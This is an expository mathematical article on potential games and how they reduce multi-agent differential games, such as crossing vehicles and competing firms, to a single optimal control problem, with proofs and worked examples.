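# Potential games as a method for solving multi-agent differential games

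## Differential games, Nash equilibrium and potential functions

A differential game models several decision-makers, called agents or players, who steer a shared system over continuous time, each trying to minimize its own cost. Examples include firms adjusting their advertising as market shares change, and two drones swapping places in the air without colliding. With one agent, the model reduces to optimal control, the theory of how a single decision-maker should steer a system. With several agents and no passage of time, it reduces to a static game of the kind economists study. Rufus Isaacs began the study of differential games in 1954 with problems of pursuit and evasion, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr, 1969), an early Harvard report, developed the theory for any number of players whose interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

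The usual solution of a differential game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy. Finding one normally means solving one optimal control problem per agent, all at once, because each solution depends on the others. Some games, however, have a potential function, a single function of everyone's strategies that tracks what each agent gains or loses by changing its own strategy. For differential games of this kind, the solution of one optimal control problem is an equilibrium. *Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021) used this to plan the flight of two quadcopters in real time.

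### States, controls and costs

Take N agents and a system that a vector x(t), the state, describes at each time t. The state holds everything about the present that bears on the future. For moving vehicles that means positions and speeds. Agent i chooses a control u_i(t) at each moment, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. The state then evolves according to a differential equation, the dynamics,

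ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u_1(t), …, u_N(t), t), with x(0) = x_0,

and agent i pays

J_i = ∫₀ᵀ L_i(x(t), u(t), t) dt + S_i(x(T)).

L_i is the running cost, which accumulates from the start to the final time T, and S_i is the terminal cost, which depends only on the final state. Each agent has its own L_i and S_i, but all agents act on the same state, so one agent's actions can change another's cost. Economists often maximise payoffs instead of minimising costs, and reversing the sign converts one form to the other.

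Two cars that approach a junction without traffic lights make a convenient picture, and *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) models this encounter as a two-player differential game. In a stripped-down version, car 1 drives east and car 2 drives north on straight lanes that cross at right angles. Let y_i be the position of car i along its own lane, with 0 at the crossing point, v_i its speed and a_i its acceleration. The state is then the four numbers (y_1, v_1, y_2, v_2), the controls are a_1 and a_2, and the dynamics are ẏ_i = v_i and v̇_i = a_i. These are decoupled dynamics: each car's position and speed depend only on its own acceleration, so the cars affect one another only through their costs. A plausible running cost for car 1 is

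L_1 = q_1 (v_1 − V_1)² + r_1 a_1² + C_12(y_1, y_2),

where V_1 is its preferred speed, q_1 and r_1 are positive weights, and C_12 is a collision term that grows as the distance √(y_1² + y_2²) between the cars shrinks. The terminal cost might be the squared distance between the car's final position and its intended one. Kavuncu and colleagues use costs of this shape for their own intersection scenario, with one part that depends only on the agent's own motion and another that depends on how close it comes to each of the others. C_12 is what car 1 pays for being near car 2, and C_21 is what car 2 pays for being near car 1. Nothing so far makes them equal.

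### Nash equilibrium, and what the agents can observe

Write u_−i for the strategies of everyone except agent i. A set of strategies ū = (ū_1, …, ū_N) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every strategy u_i that agent i could use instead,

J_i(ū_i, ū_−i) ≤ J_i(u_i, ū_−i).

Adding a small number ε to the right-hand side of the Nash equilibrium condition gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) uses this definition.

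A Nash equilibrium guarantees less than the word "solution" suggests. Starr warns against calling it optimal, since all the players could almost always do better at once if they could trust one another to keep an agreement. Two or more agents may also be able to gain by deviating together. A game may have several equilibria. In Starr's example, a man prefers the football game and his partner the fashion show, but both would rather go together than alone. Going together to either event is an equilibrium, with different costs for each of them. If each acts on the equilibrium they prefer, they spend the evening apart. The crossing plausibly has the same structure. Car 1 passing first while car 2 slows can be an equilibrium, and so can the reverse. If each car follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, both enter the crossing at the same time.

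Bressan (2011), in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, distinguishes two main types of strategy according to what the agents can observe. An open-loop strategy is a plan u_i(t) for the whole period, which the agent fixes at the start from the initial state. A feedback strategy, also called a closed-loop strategy, is a rule u_i(t, x) that sets the control from the current time and state. At the crossing, an open-loop strategy might be "brake gently for three seconds, then hold speed", and car 1 would carry it out even if car 2 stalled on the approach. With a feedback strategy, car 1 would choose its acceleration from the current positions and speeds of both cars, so it would respond to the stall.

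An optimal open-loop plan and an optimal feedback rule lead to the same trajectory when there is one decision-maker and no disturbances, but generally not when there are several agents. Starr showed that the same game can have an open-loop equilibrium and a feedback equilibrium with different trajectories and costs.

### Why equilibria are hard to compute

If agent i knew the equilibrium plans of all the others, it would face an ordinary optimal control problem, and Pontryagin's maximum principle, the standard tool of that theory, would supply conditions that its best plan must meet. One forms a function called the Hamiltonian,

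H_i = L_i(x, u_1, …, u_N, t) + λ_i · f(x, u_1, …, u_N, t),

in which λ_i(t) is a vector with one entry for each component of the state. This vector is the costate. Its entries measure how much agent i's remaining cost would change if something nudged the state slightly at time t. The conditions for an open-loop equilibrium are then, for every agent i,

λ̇_i = −∂H_i/∂x, with λ_i(T) = ∂S_i/∂x at the final state,

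∂H_i/∂u_i = 0,

together with the dynamics for x. (The condition on the control assumes that it does not sit at the edge of its permitted range.)

However, agent i does not know the others' plans, because they solve the same kind of problem and depend on agent i's plan. In Bressan's two-player formulation, each player's optimal control enters the other's problem as a parameter. All N sets of conditions must therefore be solved together.

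The crossing shows where the entanglement sits. Call car 1's costates for its own position and speed λ_y and λ_v. Its conditions come out as

a_1(t) = −λ_v(t) / (2 r_1),

λ̇_v = −2 q_1 (v_1 − V_1) − λ_y,

λ_y(t) = λ_y(T) + ∫ₜᵀ ∂C_12/∂y_1 dτ.

The integral contains car 2's position at every moment from t to the end, so how hard car 1 should brake now depends on where car 2 will be for the rest of the encounter. Car 2's equations likewise contain car 1's future positions, so neither car's equations can be solved first.

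The dynamics also give the state at time 0 but the costates at time T, and those costates depend on a final state that is unknown until the problem is solved. This is a two-point boundary value problem, which Bressan describes as hard to solve in general for games. Even a solution may not be an equilibrium, because the conditions are necessary but, outside a very restrictive setting, not sufficient.

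The number of equations is another difficulty. With n state components and N agents, the conditions comprise n state equations and nN costate equations, because every agent has a costate for the entire state. Two cars require 4 + 8 = 12 differential equations, compared with 4 + 4 = 8 for a single controller steering both. Ten cars of the same kind require 20 + 200 = 220, compared with 40. In *Hamiltonian potential functions for differential games*, Dragone, Lambertini and colleagues (2008) count n conditions on the controls and n × n costate equations for n players with one state and one control each.

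They also show that part of this burden disappears when the dynamics are decoupled. Car 1 cannot move car 2, so its costates for car 2's position and speed never enter the equations that determine its own acceleration and can be dropped. For ten cars, the number of equations then falls from 220 back to 40, the same as for a single controller, but these are still the conditions for ten different minimisations. For Starr, the main computational trouble is that each Hamiltonian is at a minimum only with respect to its own agent's control, and in general ∂H_i/∂u_j is not zero for any other agent j. An algorithm for a single control problem improves a trial plan by lowering one cost, but in a game with N costs, a change that lowers one may raise another. One can alternate between two cars, finding the best plan for each while holding the other's fixed, but in general this is not guaranteed to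 converge.

Feedback strategies make matters worse. If the other agents react to the state, then a nudge to the state changes their controls too, and agent i has to take account of that. The costate equation acquires an extra term,

λ̇_i = −∂H_i/∂x − Σ_{j≠i} (∂H_i/∂u_j)(∂φ_j/∂x),

in which φ_j(x, t) is agent j's feedback rule. The term vanishes when there is only one agent, and it vanishes for open-loop plans because they do not react to the state. Otherwise it turns a set of ordinary differential equations into partial differential equations, and Starr judged the resulting conditions virtually useless for building algorithms. The alternative is to work with value functions, which give each agent's best achievable cost from every time and state. They satisfy N coupled partial differential equations. Bressan shows that when the state has more than one dimension, this system is typically ill-posed,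 meaning that a solution need not depend stably on the data. For this reason most work on feedback equilibria stays with linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In those games the equations reduce to N coupled matrix equations that a computer can integrate.

Another approach assumes that the players interact weakly. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* expands the equilibrium in powers of a small number ε. The leading terms are the solutions of two separate optimal control problems, one for each vehicle, and each later correction requires solving only a linear-quadratic problem. Stopping at step k gives an approximate equilibrium with an error of order εᵏ. The expansion requires ε to be small enough, which seems least safe to assume when two cars are about to reach the same spot at the same time.

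### Potential functions in one-shot games

Potential functions come from the theory of one-shot games, in which each agent picks a single strategy s_i at the same time as the others, and these choices determine the costs J_i(s_1, …, s_N). This setting is less restrictive than it seems because, as Starr notes, a differential game can be regarded as a one-shot game in which each player picks a whole function of time instead of a number or a move.

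The first potential function of this kind was a device in a proof. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal studied congestion games, in which each player picks some items from a common set of resources, such as roads, and pays a delay on each that depends only on how many players use it. Write d_e(k) for the delay on road e when k players use it, and k_e for the number who actually do. Rosenthal's function is

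Φ = Σ_e [d_e(1) + d_e(2) + … + d_e(k_e)].

Suppose one driver leaves road e for road g. The sum for e loses its last term, d_e(k_e), which is the driver's delay on e. The sum for g gains the term d_g(k_g + 1), the driver's new delay on g. So Φ changes by the same amount as that driver's delay, whoever the driver is and whatever the others are doing.

For example, suppose two drivers each choose between road A, with delay 1 + k², and road B, with delay 2 + k², where k is the number of drivers on the road. If both take A, each has a delay of 5, and Φ = 2 + 5 = 7. If they split, the driver on A has a delay of 2 and the driver on B has a delay of 3, and Φ = 2 + 3 = 5. If both take B, each has a delay of 6, and Φ = 3 + 6 = 9. A driver who leaves a shared A for an empty B cuts their delay from 5 to 3, and Φ falls from 7 to 5. A driver who leaves a shared B for an empty A cuts their delay from 6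 to 2, and Φ falls from 9 to 5. Φ matches only the changes in delay that one driver can cause by switching alone, and it does not generally equal the drivers' total delay, which is 10, 5 and 12 in the three cases.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned the device into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). They separated several kinds of potential according to how closely the function follows the agents' costs. Let agent i change from s_i to s_i′ while everyone else stays put, and write ΔJ_i for the change in its cost and ΔΦ for the change in the function. Then Φ is

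- an exact potential function if ΔJ_i = ΔΦ for every agent and every such change;
- a weighted potential function if ΔJ_i = w_i ΔΦ, where w_i is a positive constant that may differ between agents;
- an ordinal potential function if ΔJ_i and ΔΦ always have the same sign.

Every exact potential is a weighted potential with all the constants w_i equal to 1, and every weighted potential is an ordinal potential. Dividing each agent's cost by its w_i gives a game for which the weighted potential is exact. More recent work also relaxes the exact definition with α-potential functions, whose change may differ from each agent's change in cost by up to α.

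An exact potential puts the costs in a particular form. When agent i changes its strategy, J_i and Φ move by the same amount, so their difference stays where it was and can depend only on what the others do. Hence

J_i(s) = Φ(s) + c_i(s_−i).

Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, describes each agent's payoff in a potential game as the sum of a term common to all agents and a term that depends only on the opponents' behaviour. The second term can be large and can differ greatly between agents, but it does not affect what an agent should do, because the agent cannot change it.

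Any set of strategies s̄ that minimises Φ is a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could lower its cost by changing only its own strategy, Φ would also fall, by the same amount if the potential is exact, by that amount divided by w_i if it is weighted, and by some positive amount if it is ordinal. This is impossible because Φ is already at its minimum. An equilibrium need not minimise Φ, however, because two agents changing their strategies together might lower Φ even when no agent can do so alone.

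Yildiz (2024) states two consequences in *Potential Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides. First, every game with a potential and finitely many strategies has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, because Φ takes finitely many values and so has a smallest one. The same holds with infinitely many strategies if the strategy sets are compact and the costs continuous. Second, if agents take turns making any change that lowers their own cost, Φ falls at every step, so in a finite game the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. This alternating procedure has no such guarantee in a general game.

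### Two tests for an exact potential

Given a game, one would like to know whether an exact potential exists without having to guess it. When strategies are numbers in an interval and costs are smooth, derivatives settle the question. If Φ exists, then ∂J_i/∂s_i = ∂Φ/∂s_i for every agent. The mixed second derivatives of Φ do not depend on the order of differentiation, so

∂²J_i/∂s_i∂s_j = ∂²J_j/∂s_i∂s_j for every pair i, j.

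Conversely, if the cross-derivatives agree everywhere, we can recover Φ by integrating the agents' marginal costs ∂J_i/∂s_i along any smooth path from a fixed starting point, and the result does not depend on the path. Dragone and colleagues make the link to physics, where a force field that has a potential is called conservative. The condition on the cross-derivatives means that agent j's strategy must affect agent i's marginal cost as strongly as agent i's strategy affects agent j's. Sandholm derives a similar symmetry for large populations, where newcomers who choose strategy j must change the payoff to strategy i as much as newcomers who choose i change the payoff to j.

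The Cournot model of competition between firms shows how demanding this condition is. Firm i produces a quantity q_i at a cost of c per unit, and all firms sell at a price P(Q) that depends on total output Q, so firm i's profit is q_i (P(Q) − c). The cross-derivative of this profit with respect to q_i and q_j is P′(Q) + q_i P″(Q), and for firm j's profit it is P′(Q) + q_j P″(Q). The two are equal at all output levels only if P″ is zero. Yildiz concludes that the game has an exact potential if and only if demand is linear.

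An ordinal potential exists for any demand curve. One such potential is the product of all the firms' outputs multiplied by P(Q) − c. This equals firm i's profit times the other firms' outputs, which are positive and outside its control, so a change in firm i's output raises the function exactly when it raises firm i's profit. Ordinal potentials are therefore much more common than exact ones. They are also harder to detect, and Monderer and Shapley remarked that they knew of no comparable derivative condition for them.

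The other test needs no derivatives and works for any strategy sets. It considers cycles in which agents change strategies one at a time until all have returned to their initial strategies, and it adds up the change in the moving agent's cost at each step. An exact potential Φ exists if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle. If Φ exists, each cost change equals the change in Φ, so the changes sum to zero when Φ returns to its initial value. Yildiz notes that it is enough to check four-step cycles, in which two agents each switch to a second strategy and back while the others keep theirs fixed.

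### The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies

The prisoner's dilemma passes the test, which may be surprising because it is the standard example of individual interest working against the common good. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoffs to player 1 and player 2, followed by the value of a potential function. Since the players want high payoffs, the potential function is maximised.

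| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 (potential 0) | 0, 5 (potential 2) |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 (potential 2) | 1, 1 (potential 3) |

Both players start by cooperating. Player 1 defects and gains 2, then Player 2 defects and gains 1. Player 1 returns to cooperating and loses 1, then Player 2 does the same and loses 2. These changes sum to zero. Because each player has two strategies, the only other four-step cycle is the same one in reverse.

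The potential is highest when both defect, which is the game's only equilibrium and leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. Each player's payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player, which is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects. All the harm the players do to one another is in this second term, which a player cannot influence and the potential leaves out. A potential function therefore doesn't show whether the agents share interests. It describes their incentives to change their own behaviour, and one function can describe these incentives for both players even when their interests are quite opposed.

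A small change to one payoff destroys the exact potential. Yildiz starts from a dilemma with payoffs of 5, 5 for mutual cooperation, 0, 6 and 6, 0 when one side defects, and 1, 1 for mutual defection, and then raises player 2's payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2. The gains around the cycle become 1, 2, −1 and −1, which sum to 1 instead of 0. There is no weighted potential either, because player 2's gains of 2 and −1 do not cancel after division by any positive constant. An ordinal potential still exists because defecting raises each player's payoff whatever the other does. It can take the value 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection.

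Matching pennies has neither an exact nor an ordinal potential. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they do not. Suppose both show heads. B gains 2 by switching to tails, going from a loss of 1 to a win of 1. A then gains 2 by switching to tails, B gains 2 by switching back to heads, and A gains 2 by doing the same, which returns both players to heads. The gains sum to 8, whereas an exact potential would require them to sum to zero. An ordinal potential is also impossible because it would have to rise at each of the four switches and end at its starting value. Bressan uses the game as an example with no equilibrium unless the players may randomise. Two players who keep switching in turn to their best replies repeat this loop forever.

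The same problem affects other two-player games in which one payoff is the negative of the other. By the derivative test, such a game has an exact potential only if the cross-derivative of player 1's payoff equals its own negative, and so is zero everywhere. The payoff is then a sum of one term in s_1 and another in s_2, so neither player's choice affects the other's best choice. The same argument holds with positive weights. Pursuit and evasion games, the problems Isaacs began with, therefore have no exact or weighted potential except in trivial cases.

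The definition of an exact potential applies unchanged to differential games if a strategy means a whole plan of controls. It is harder to check, however, because a change of plan alters the state at every later moment and each agent's cost accumulates over time. Dragone and colleagues show the difference using the necessary conditions. In a one-shot game, a potential has to reproduce only the agents' conditions on their own choices, but in a differential game it also has to reproduce the costate equations.

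## How a differential game becomes one optimal control problem

Comparing the agents' total costs directly avoids the costate equations. If no agent can affect another's state and the costs split in a suitable way, one can prove in four steps that the solution of one control problem is an equilibrium of the game.

### The reduction theorem

Give each agent i a state x_i of its own with decoupled dynamics,

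ẋ_i = f_i(x_i, u_i, t),

and write x_−i for the states of all the other agents. Suppose that every agent's running and terminal costs split into two parts,

L_i = p(x, u, t) + c_i(x_−i, u_−i, t),

S_i = s̄(x(T)) + s_i(x_−i(T)).

The common part, p and s̄, is the same for every agent and may depend on all the states and controls. The residual, c_i and s_i, may differ from agent to agent, but it must not contain agent i's own state or control. Now imagine a single decision-maker who chooses all the agents' controls and pays only the common part,

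P(u) = ∫₀ᵀ p(x(t), u(t), t) dt + s̄(x(T)).

According to the theorem, any open-loop controls u* that minimise P are an open-loop Nash equilibrium of the game. Kavuncu and colleagues restate this result from earlier work on potential differential games without proving it, and add that less restrictive conditions exist. The two cars at the crossing meet the theorem's condition if C_12 and C_21 are the same function.

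The single decision-maker is only a computational device. No agent in the game has P as its own objective, and the agents need not cooperate or even know that P exists.

### The proof

Let u* minimise P, and pick any agent i.

1. Add up agent i's costs over time. The total is J_i(u) = P(u) + R_i, where R_i = ∫₀ᵀ c_i(x_−i, u_−i, t) dt + s_i(x_−i(T)) collects the residual.
2. Let agent i alone switch from u_i* to some other plan u_i. Every other agent j keeps its plan u_j*, starts from the same point and obeys ẋ_j = f_j(x_j, u_j*, t). Neither x_i nor u_i appears in that equation, so x_j follows the same path as before. R_i depends only on the other agents' paths and plans, so it stays constant.
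3. Subtract agent i's cost before the switch from its cost after it. R_i cancels, which leaves J_i(u_i, u*_−i) − J_i(u*) = P(u_i, u*_−i) − P(u*).
4. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because u* minimises P over all combinations of plans, including those that differ from u* only in agent i's plan. Agent i therefore cannot lower its cost by switching. Since i was any agent, u* is a Nash equilibrium.

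Only step 2 relies on decoupled dynamics. That step also relies on open-loop strategies, since agents with feedback strategies would change their controls if agent i's state changed.

The proof uses no derivatives and does not assume convexity, so the dynamics may be nonlinear and the collision costs may have kinks. It does require u* to be a global minimum of P. If u* is only a local minimum, a large change of plan could lower P, so step 4 rules out only small deviations.

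The method also needs P to have a minimum. Kavuncu and colleagues write that a potential game is guaranteed to have an equilibrium, but this can fail when the control problem has no solution. Suppose an agent starts at 0, moves with velocity u, and has a cost equal to the integral of x² + (u² − 1)². By switching rapidly between u = 1 and u = −1, it can bring its cost as close to zero as it likes, but it cannot reach zero, because it would have to stay at 0 while moving at speed 1. If two such agents have costs that don't depend on each other, their game has an exact potential, the sum of their costs, but no equilibrium in open-loop plans. *Dynamic Potential Games with Constraints* (Zazo, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues, 2015) makes the existence of a solution a separate assumption. It works in discrete time, where an agent cannot switch infinitely fast, and there a solution exists if, for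 example, the potential is continuous and the permitted states and actions form bounded sets.

The proof also allows limits on what agents may do. A limit on each agent separately, such as a vehicle's top speed, leaves the proof unchanged, but a limit that several agents share, such as the capacity of a power line, makes the plans open to one agent depend on what the others do. *Open-loop potential difference games with inequality constraints* (Prasad and Reddy, 2020) covers this case for difference games, the discrete-time counterpart of differential games. Step 4 still holds because any deviation that respects the shared limit, given the others' plans, is also open to the single decision-maker. Each agent's own problem has a multiplier on the shared limit, which measures how much that agent's cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser. These multipliers can differ between agents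 in other equilibria, but they are equal in the equilibrium found this way.

The reduction also works with random disturbances, provided that the noise in each agent's state does not depend on what the others do. Expected costs replace the original costs, and step 2 holds as before. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same step for a different purpose, in noisy games that need not have a potential. Once the other players' states are fixed, convexity assumptions make each player's cost a convex function of its own plan, so the first-order conditions, which in general are only necessary, become sufficient for an equilibrium.

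### Two agents on a line

A small example lets one carry out the reduction by hand. Two agents start at position 0 on a line and move for one unit of time, each choosing its own velocity, so that ẋ_i = u_i. Agent i pays

J_i = ∫₀¹ u_i² dt + (x_i(1) − d_i)² + q_i (x_1(1) − x_2(1))².

The first term is the cost of moving. The second penalises the agent for ending away from its target d_i, and the third for ending far from the other agent. Let the targets be d_1 = 1 and d_2 = −1 and the weights q_1 = q_2 = 1. Each agent must then compromise between reaching its own target and ending near the other agent.

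Whatever the other agent does, a constant velocity is best. Write z_i for agent i's end position x_i(1), which equals the integral of u_i because the agent starts at 0. Then

∫₀¹ (u_i − z_i)² dt = ∫₀¹ u_i² dt − z_i².

The left-hand side is never negative, so the cost of moving is at least z_i², and it equals z_i² only if u_i = z_i throughout. The other two terms depend only on where the agents end. An agent that intends to reach z_i therefore does so most cheaply at the constant velocity z_i, and the costs reduce to

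J_i = z_i² + (z_i − d_i)² + q_i (z_1 − z_2)².

To solve the game directly, set the derivative of J_1 with respect to z_1 and that of J_2 with respect to z_2 to zero. After division by 2, the two conditions are

3z_1 − z_2 = 1,

3z_2 − z_1 = −1.

Each contains the other agent's end position, so one has to solve them together. The solution is z_1 = 1/4 and z_2 = −1/4.

For the reduction, take p = u_1² + u_2² as the common running cost and s̄ = (z_1 − 1)² + (z_2 + 1)² + (z_1 − z_2)² as the common terminal cost. Agent 1's residual is then −u_2² in the running cost and −(z_2 + 1)² in the terminal cost. Both involve only agent 2, and agent 2's residual likewise involves only agent 1. The single decision-maker also does best with constant velocities, and so minimises

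P = z_1² + z_2² + (z_1 − 1)² + (z_2 + 1)² + (z_1 − z_2)².

P stays the same if we swap the agents and reverse the line. It is also strictly convex, so its only minimum must have z_2 = −z_1. Substituting this gives P = 8z_1² − 4z_1 + 2, which is smallest at z_1 = 1/4. The end positions are again 1/4 and −1/4.

Each agent has a cost of 1/16 + 9/16 + 1/4 = 7/8 at this equilibrium. The two costs add up to 7/4, while P is only 3/2, because P counts the gap between the agents once and each agent's cost includes it. If agent 1 instead goes to 1/2, which would be its best choice if its cost did not include the gap, its cost rises from 14/16 to 17/16 and P rises from 24/16 to 27/16, so both change by the same amount, 3/16.

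In this small example, minimising P takes the same arithmetic as before, because setting its derivatives to zero gives the same two equations. But these equations are now the conditions for a minimum of one function, so an algorithm can reach the solution by repeatedly lowering P. For the ten cars discussed earlier, the 40 equations that describe ten separate minimisations become the conditions for a single minimisation.

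### When one agent can move another

Changing the example's dynamics shows what goes wrong without step 2. Suppose agent 2 walks on a platform that agent 1 pushes, so that ẋ_1 = u_1 but ẋ_2 = u_1 + u_2, while the costs stay the same. Constant velocities are still best, so the end positions are z_1 = u_1 and z_2 = u_1 + u_2. The gap between the agents is now −u_2, which agent 1 cannot influence. Agent 1 therefore balances only its effort against the distance to its target and chooses u_1 = 1/2. Agent 2's best reply is u_2 = −1/2. In this equilibrium the agents end at 1/2 and 0.

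Minimising P under the new dynamics gives u_1 = 1/8 and u_2 = −3/8, which is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 switches from 1/8 to 1/2, its own cost falls from 59/64 to 41/64, but P rises from 104/64 to 131/64. The difference comes from the residual. Agent 1's switch moves agent 2 from −1/4 to 1/8, further from agent 2's target. This increases the term (z_2 + 1)² in P, which agent 1's own cost does not include.

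When every agent can move a shared state, the split has to be stricter. Prasad and Reddy show that the reduction still works if the residual contains only the other agents' controls, not the state, because the others' plans stay fixed when agent i deviates, even if the state changes. This condition requires all agents to have the same state-dependent costs. In the platform game, each agent's cost would have to include the other's distance from its target as well as its own.

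### The weak and the strong definition

The term "potential differential game" has two meanings. Under the weak definition, which both Kavuncu et al. and Prasad and Reddy adopt, a game is potential if there is an optimal control problem whose every solution is an equilibrium of the game. The strong definition requires the game to have an exact potential in Monderer and Shapley's sense, defined over whole strategies instead of single moves.

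Taken literally, the weak definition excludes very little. Any game with an open-loop equilibrium u*(t) would count as potential, since u* is the only solution to the problem of minimising the integral of |u(t) − u*(t)|². This control problem is useless because one must know the equilibrium to write it down. The weak definition is useful only together with its accompanying theorems, which build the control problem from the agents' costs.

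A game of pure conflict shows how far apart the definitions are. Let two agents start at 0 with ẋ_i = u_i, and let agent 1 pay

J_1 = ∫₀¹ (u_1² − u_2²) dt + 2 x_1(1) x_2(1),

while agent 2 pays J_2 = −J_1. As before, constant velocities are best. Agent 1's best reply to an end position z_2 is z_1 = −z_2, and agent 2's best reply to z_1 is z_2 = z_1. The only equilibrium is for both to stand still. The control problem of minimising the integral of u_1² + u_2² has the same solution, so the game is potential in the weak sense. It has no exact potential, because the cross-derivative of J_1 with respect to z_1 and z_2 is 2 and that of J_2 is −2.

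The difference matters if the agents have to find the equilibrium themselves. If they take turns giving their best replies, starting from end positions (1, 1), they move to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1), and repeat this loop forever. An exact potential would rule out this loop, as it would the one in matching pennies. The strong definition also has a natural relaxation, the α-potential functions that *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* uses. The weak definition, which does not compare changes in cost, has no similar relaxation.

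Guo and Zhang (2023), in *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games*, start from the strong definition and prove that a dynamic game is a potential game exactly when each player's objective splits into a common term and a term that the player cannot influence, as in one-shot games. They state this for strategies that react to the state, but the algebra is the same for open-loop plans. Step 3 of the reduction theorem's proof above establishes the strong property with P as the potential, which is more than the weak definition requires.

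The strong property cannot be checked one moment at a time because, as Guo and Zhang point out, a dynamic game can fail to be potential even if the costs at every state form a static potential game. The platform game is an example. At each fixed state, the agents' running costs are u_1² and u_2², which have the potential u_1² + u_2², but an action also changes later states, and through them the residual.

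*Deterministic Markov Nash Equilibria for Potential Discrete-Time Stochastic Games* (Fonseca-Morales, 2022) uses a function P that matches every change in a player's cost at the current step. It also requires the dynamics to satisfy a condition on future costs. When a player changes its current action, its expected future costs must change by the same amount as the expected future values of P. Two simple cases satisfy this condition. Either no player's actions affect how the state evolves, or the residual, which is the difference between a player's cost and P, does not vary with the state.

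Zazo and colleagues write their matching condition with the same states under both sequences of actions, so it constrains the costs only at given states. It extends to total costs only if the deviating player cannot affect the states in its residual, which decoupled dynamics guarantee.

### The Hamiltonian potential

Dragone and colleagues chose a different route and looked for a single Hamiltonian that reproduces the equilibrium conditions of all the agents. Their working paper of 2008 considers n firms, each with one control u_i and one state x_i, that maximise discounted profits over an infinite horizon. Firm i's Hamiltonian is

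H_i = π_i + λ_ii ẋ_i + Σ_{j≠i} λ_ij ẋ_j,

where π_i is its profit at each moment. The costate λ_ii measures what a little more of its own state is worth to firm i, and λ_ij what a little more of firm j's state is worth to firm i.

A single controller has only one costate for each state, so Dragone and colleagues restrict themselves to games in which the cross terms λ_ij either can be zero at all times or do not enter the equations that determine firm i's control. A Hamiltonian potential is then a function H^P of the controls, the states and the n remaining costates such that, for every i,

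∂H^P/∂u_i = ∂H_i/∂u_i and ∂H^P/∂x_i = ∂H_i/∂x_i.

The test for such a function is the same as for one-shot games, except that each firm's state counts as a variable alongside its control. The cross-derivatives of the 2n expressions on the right must agree. They always agree if the Hamiltonians are sums of terms that each contain only one control or one state.

The paper applies this to a game of advertising that George Leitmann, one of its authors, had published with W. E. Schmitendorf in 1978. Two firms sell substitutes. Firm 1's market share x_1 follows

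ẋ_1 = u_1 − c_1u_1²/2 − b_1x_1 − a_1x_1u_2,

where u_1 is its spending on advertising, and firm 2's share follows the mirror image. Advertising brings in customers with diminishing returns, and some customers drift away at the rate b_1. The last term describes how the rival's advertising lures away a fraction of the customers that firm 1 already has. Firm 1's profit is p_1x_1 − u_1.

Firm 1 gains nothing from firm 2's market share as such, so λ_12 can be zero. The derivatives that a Hamiltonian potential would have to reproduce include

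∂H_1/∂x_1 = p_1 − λ_11(b_1 + a_1u_2),

∂H_2/∂u_2 = −1 + λ_22(1 − c_2u_2).

The derivative of the first expression with respect to u_2 is −a_1λ_11, and the derivative of the second with respect to x_1 is zero. Since λ_11 is positive, the two differ and the game has no Hamiltonian potential. Dragone and colleagues reach the same conclusion by building a candidate potential whose derivatives are correct for the states but wrong for the controls. Correcting the control derivatives makes the state derivatives wrong.

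The cause is the product x_1u_2, in which one firm's control multiplies the other's state. Comparing total profits shows that the game is not potential in the strong sense either. Suppose firm 1 advertises on Monday and firm 2 on Tuesday. Firm 2's campaign makes firm 1's less valuable, because it lures away some of the customers firm 1 won on Monday. Firm 1's campaign does not change the value of firm 2's, because on Monday firm 2 had not yet won the customers its own campaign would bring. An exact potential would require these two effects to be equal.

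Dragone and colleagues then simplify the game. Market shares now follow

ẋ_i = u_i + s u_j − δx_i,

and profit is p x_i − b u_i². The spillover s lies between −1 and 1, and its effect no longer depends on how many customers a firm has. With λ_12 = λ_21 = 0, the derivatives are −2bu_i + λ_ii for the controls and p − δλ_ii for the states. None of them contains a variable that belongs to the other firm, and the Hamiltonian potential is

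H^P = p(x_1 + x_2) − b(u_1² + u_2²) + λ_11(u_1 − δx_1) + λ_22(u_2 − δx_2).

The spillover does not appear in H^P, which is the Hamiltonian of an ordinary control problem in which one owner runs both firms and believes that advertising by one has no effect on the other. With a discount rate of ρ, that owner would have each firm advertise at the constant rate p/(2b(ρ + δ)), which is also the equilibrium of the game. Substituting this rate into the original dynamics gives the true market shares, which settle at (1 + s)p/(2bδ(ρ + δ)). An owner who knew about the spillover and maximised joint profit would advertise 1 + s times as much, and not at all if s = −1.

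This game also has an exact potential, even though each firm's advertising affects the other's state. One more unit of advertising by firm i at some moment adds p/(ρ + δ) to firm i's later revenue, discounted to that moment, whatever firm j does. Firm j's advertising adds s times as much to firm i's revenue. Firm i cannot influence that contribution, so it belongs to the residual. Decoupled dynamics are therefore sufficient for the reduction and convenient to check, but not necessary.

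The two routes coincide in another of the paper's examples, in which two firms invest in the quality of their products. Each firm's quality depends only on its own investment, and its market share rises with its own quality and falls with its rival's. The cross costates are not zero, because each firm benefits when its rival's quality falls, but they don't influence investment, because neither firm can affect its rival's quality. The resulting H^P is the Hamiltonian of the control problem that the reduction theorem would give, where the common part is both firms' revenue from their own quality minus their investment costs.

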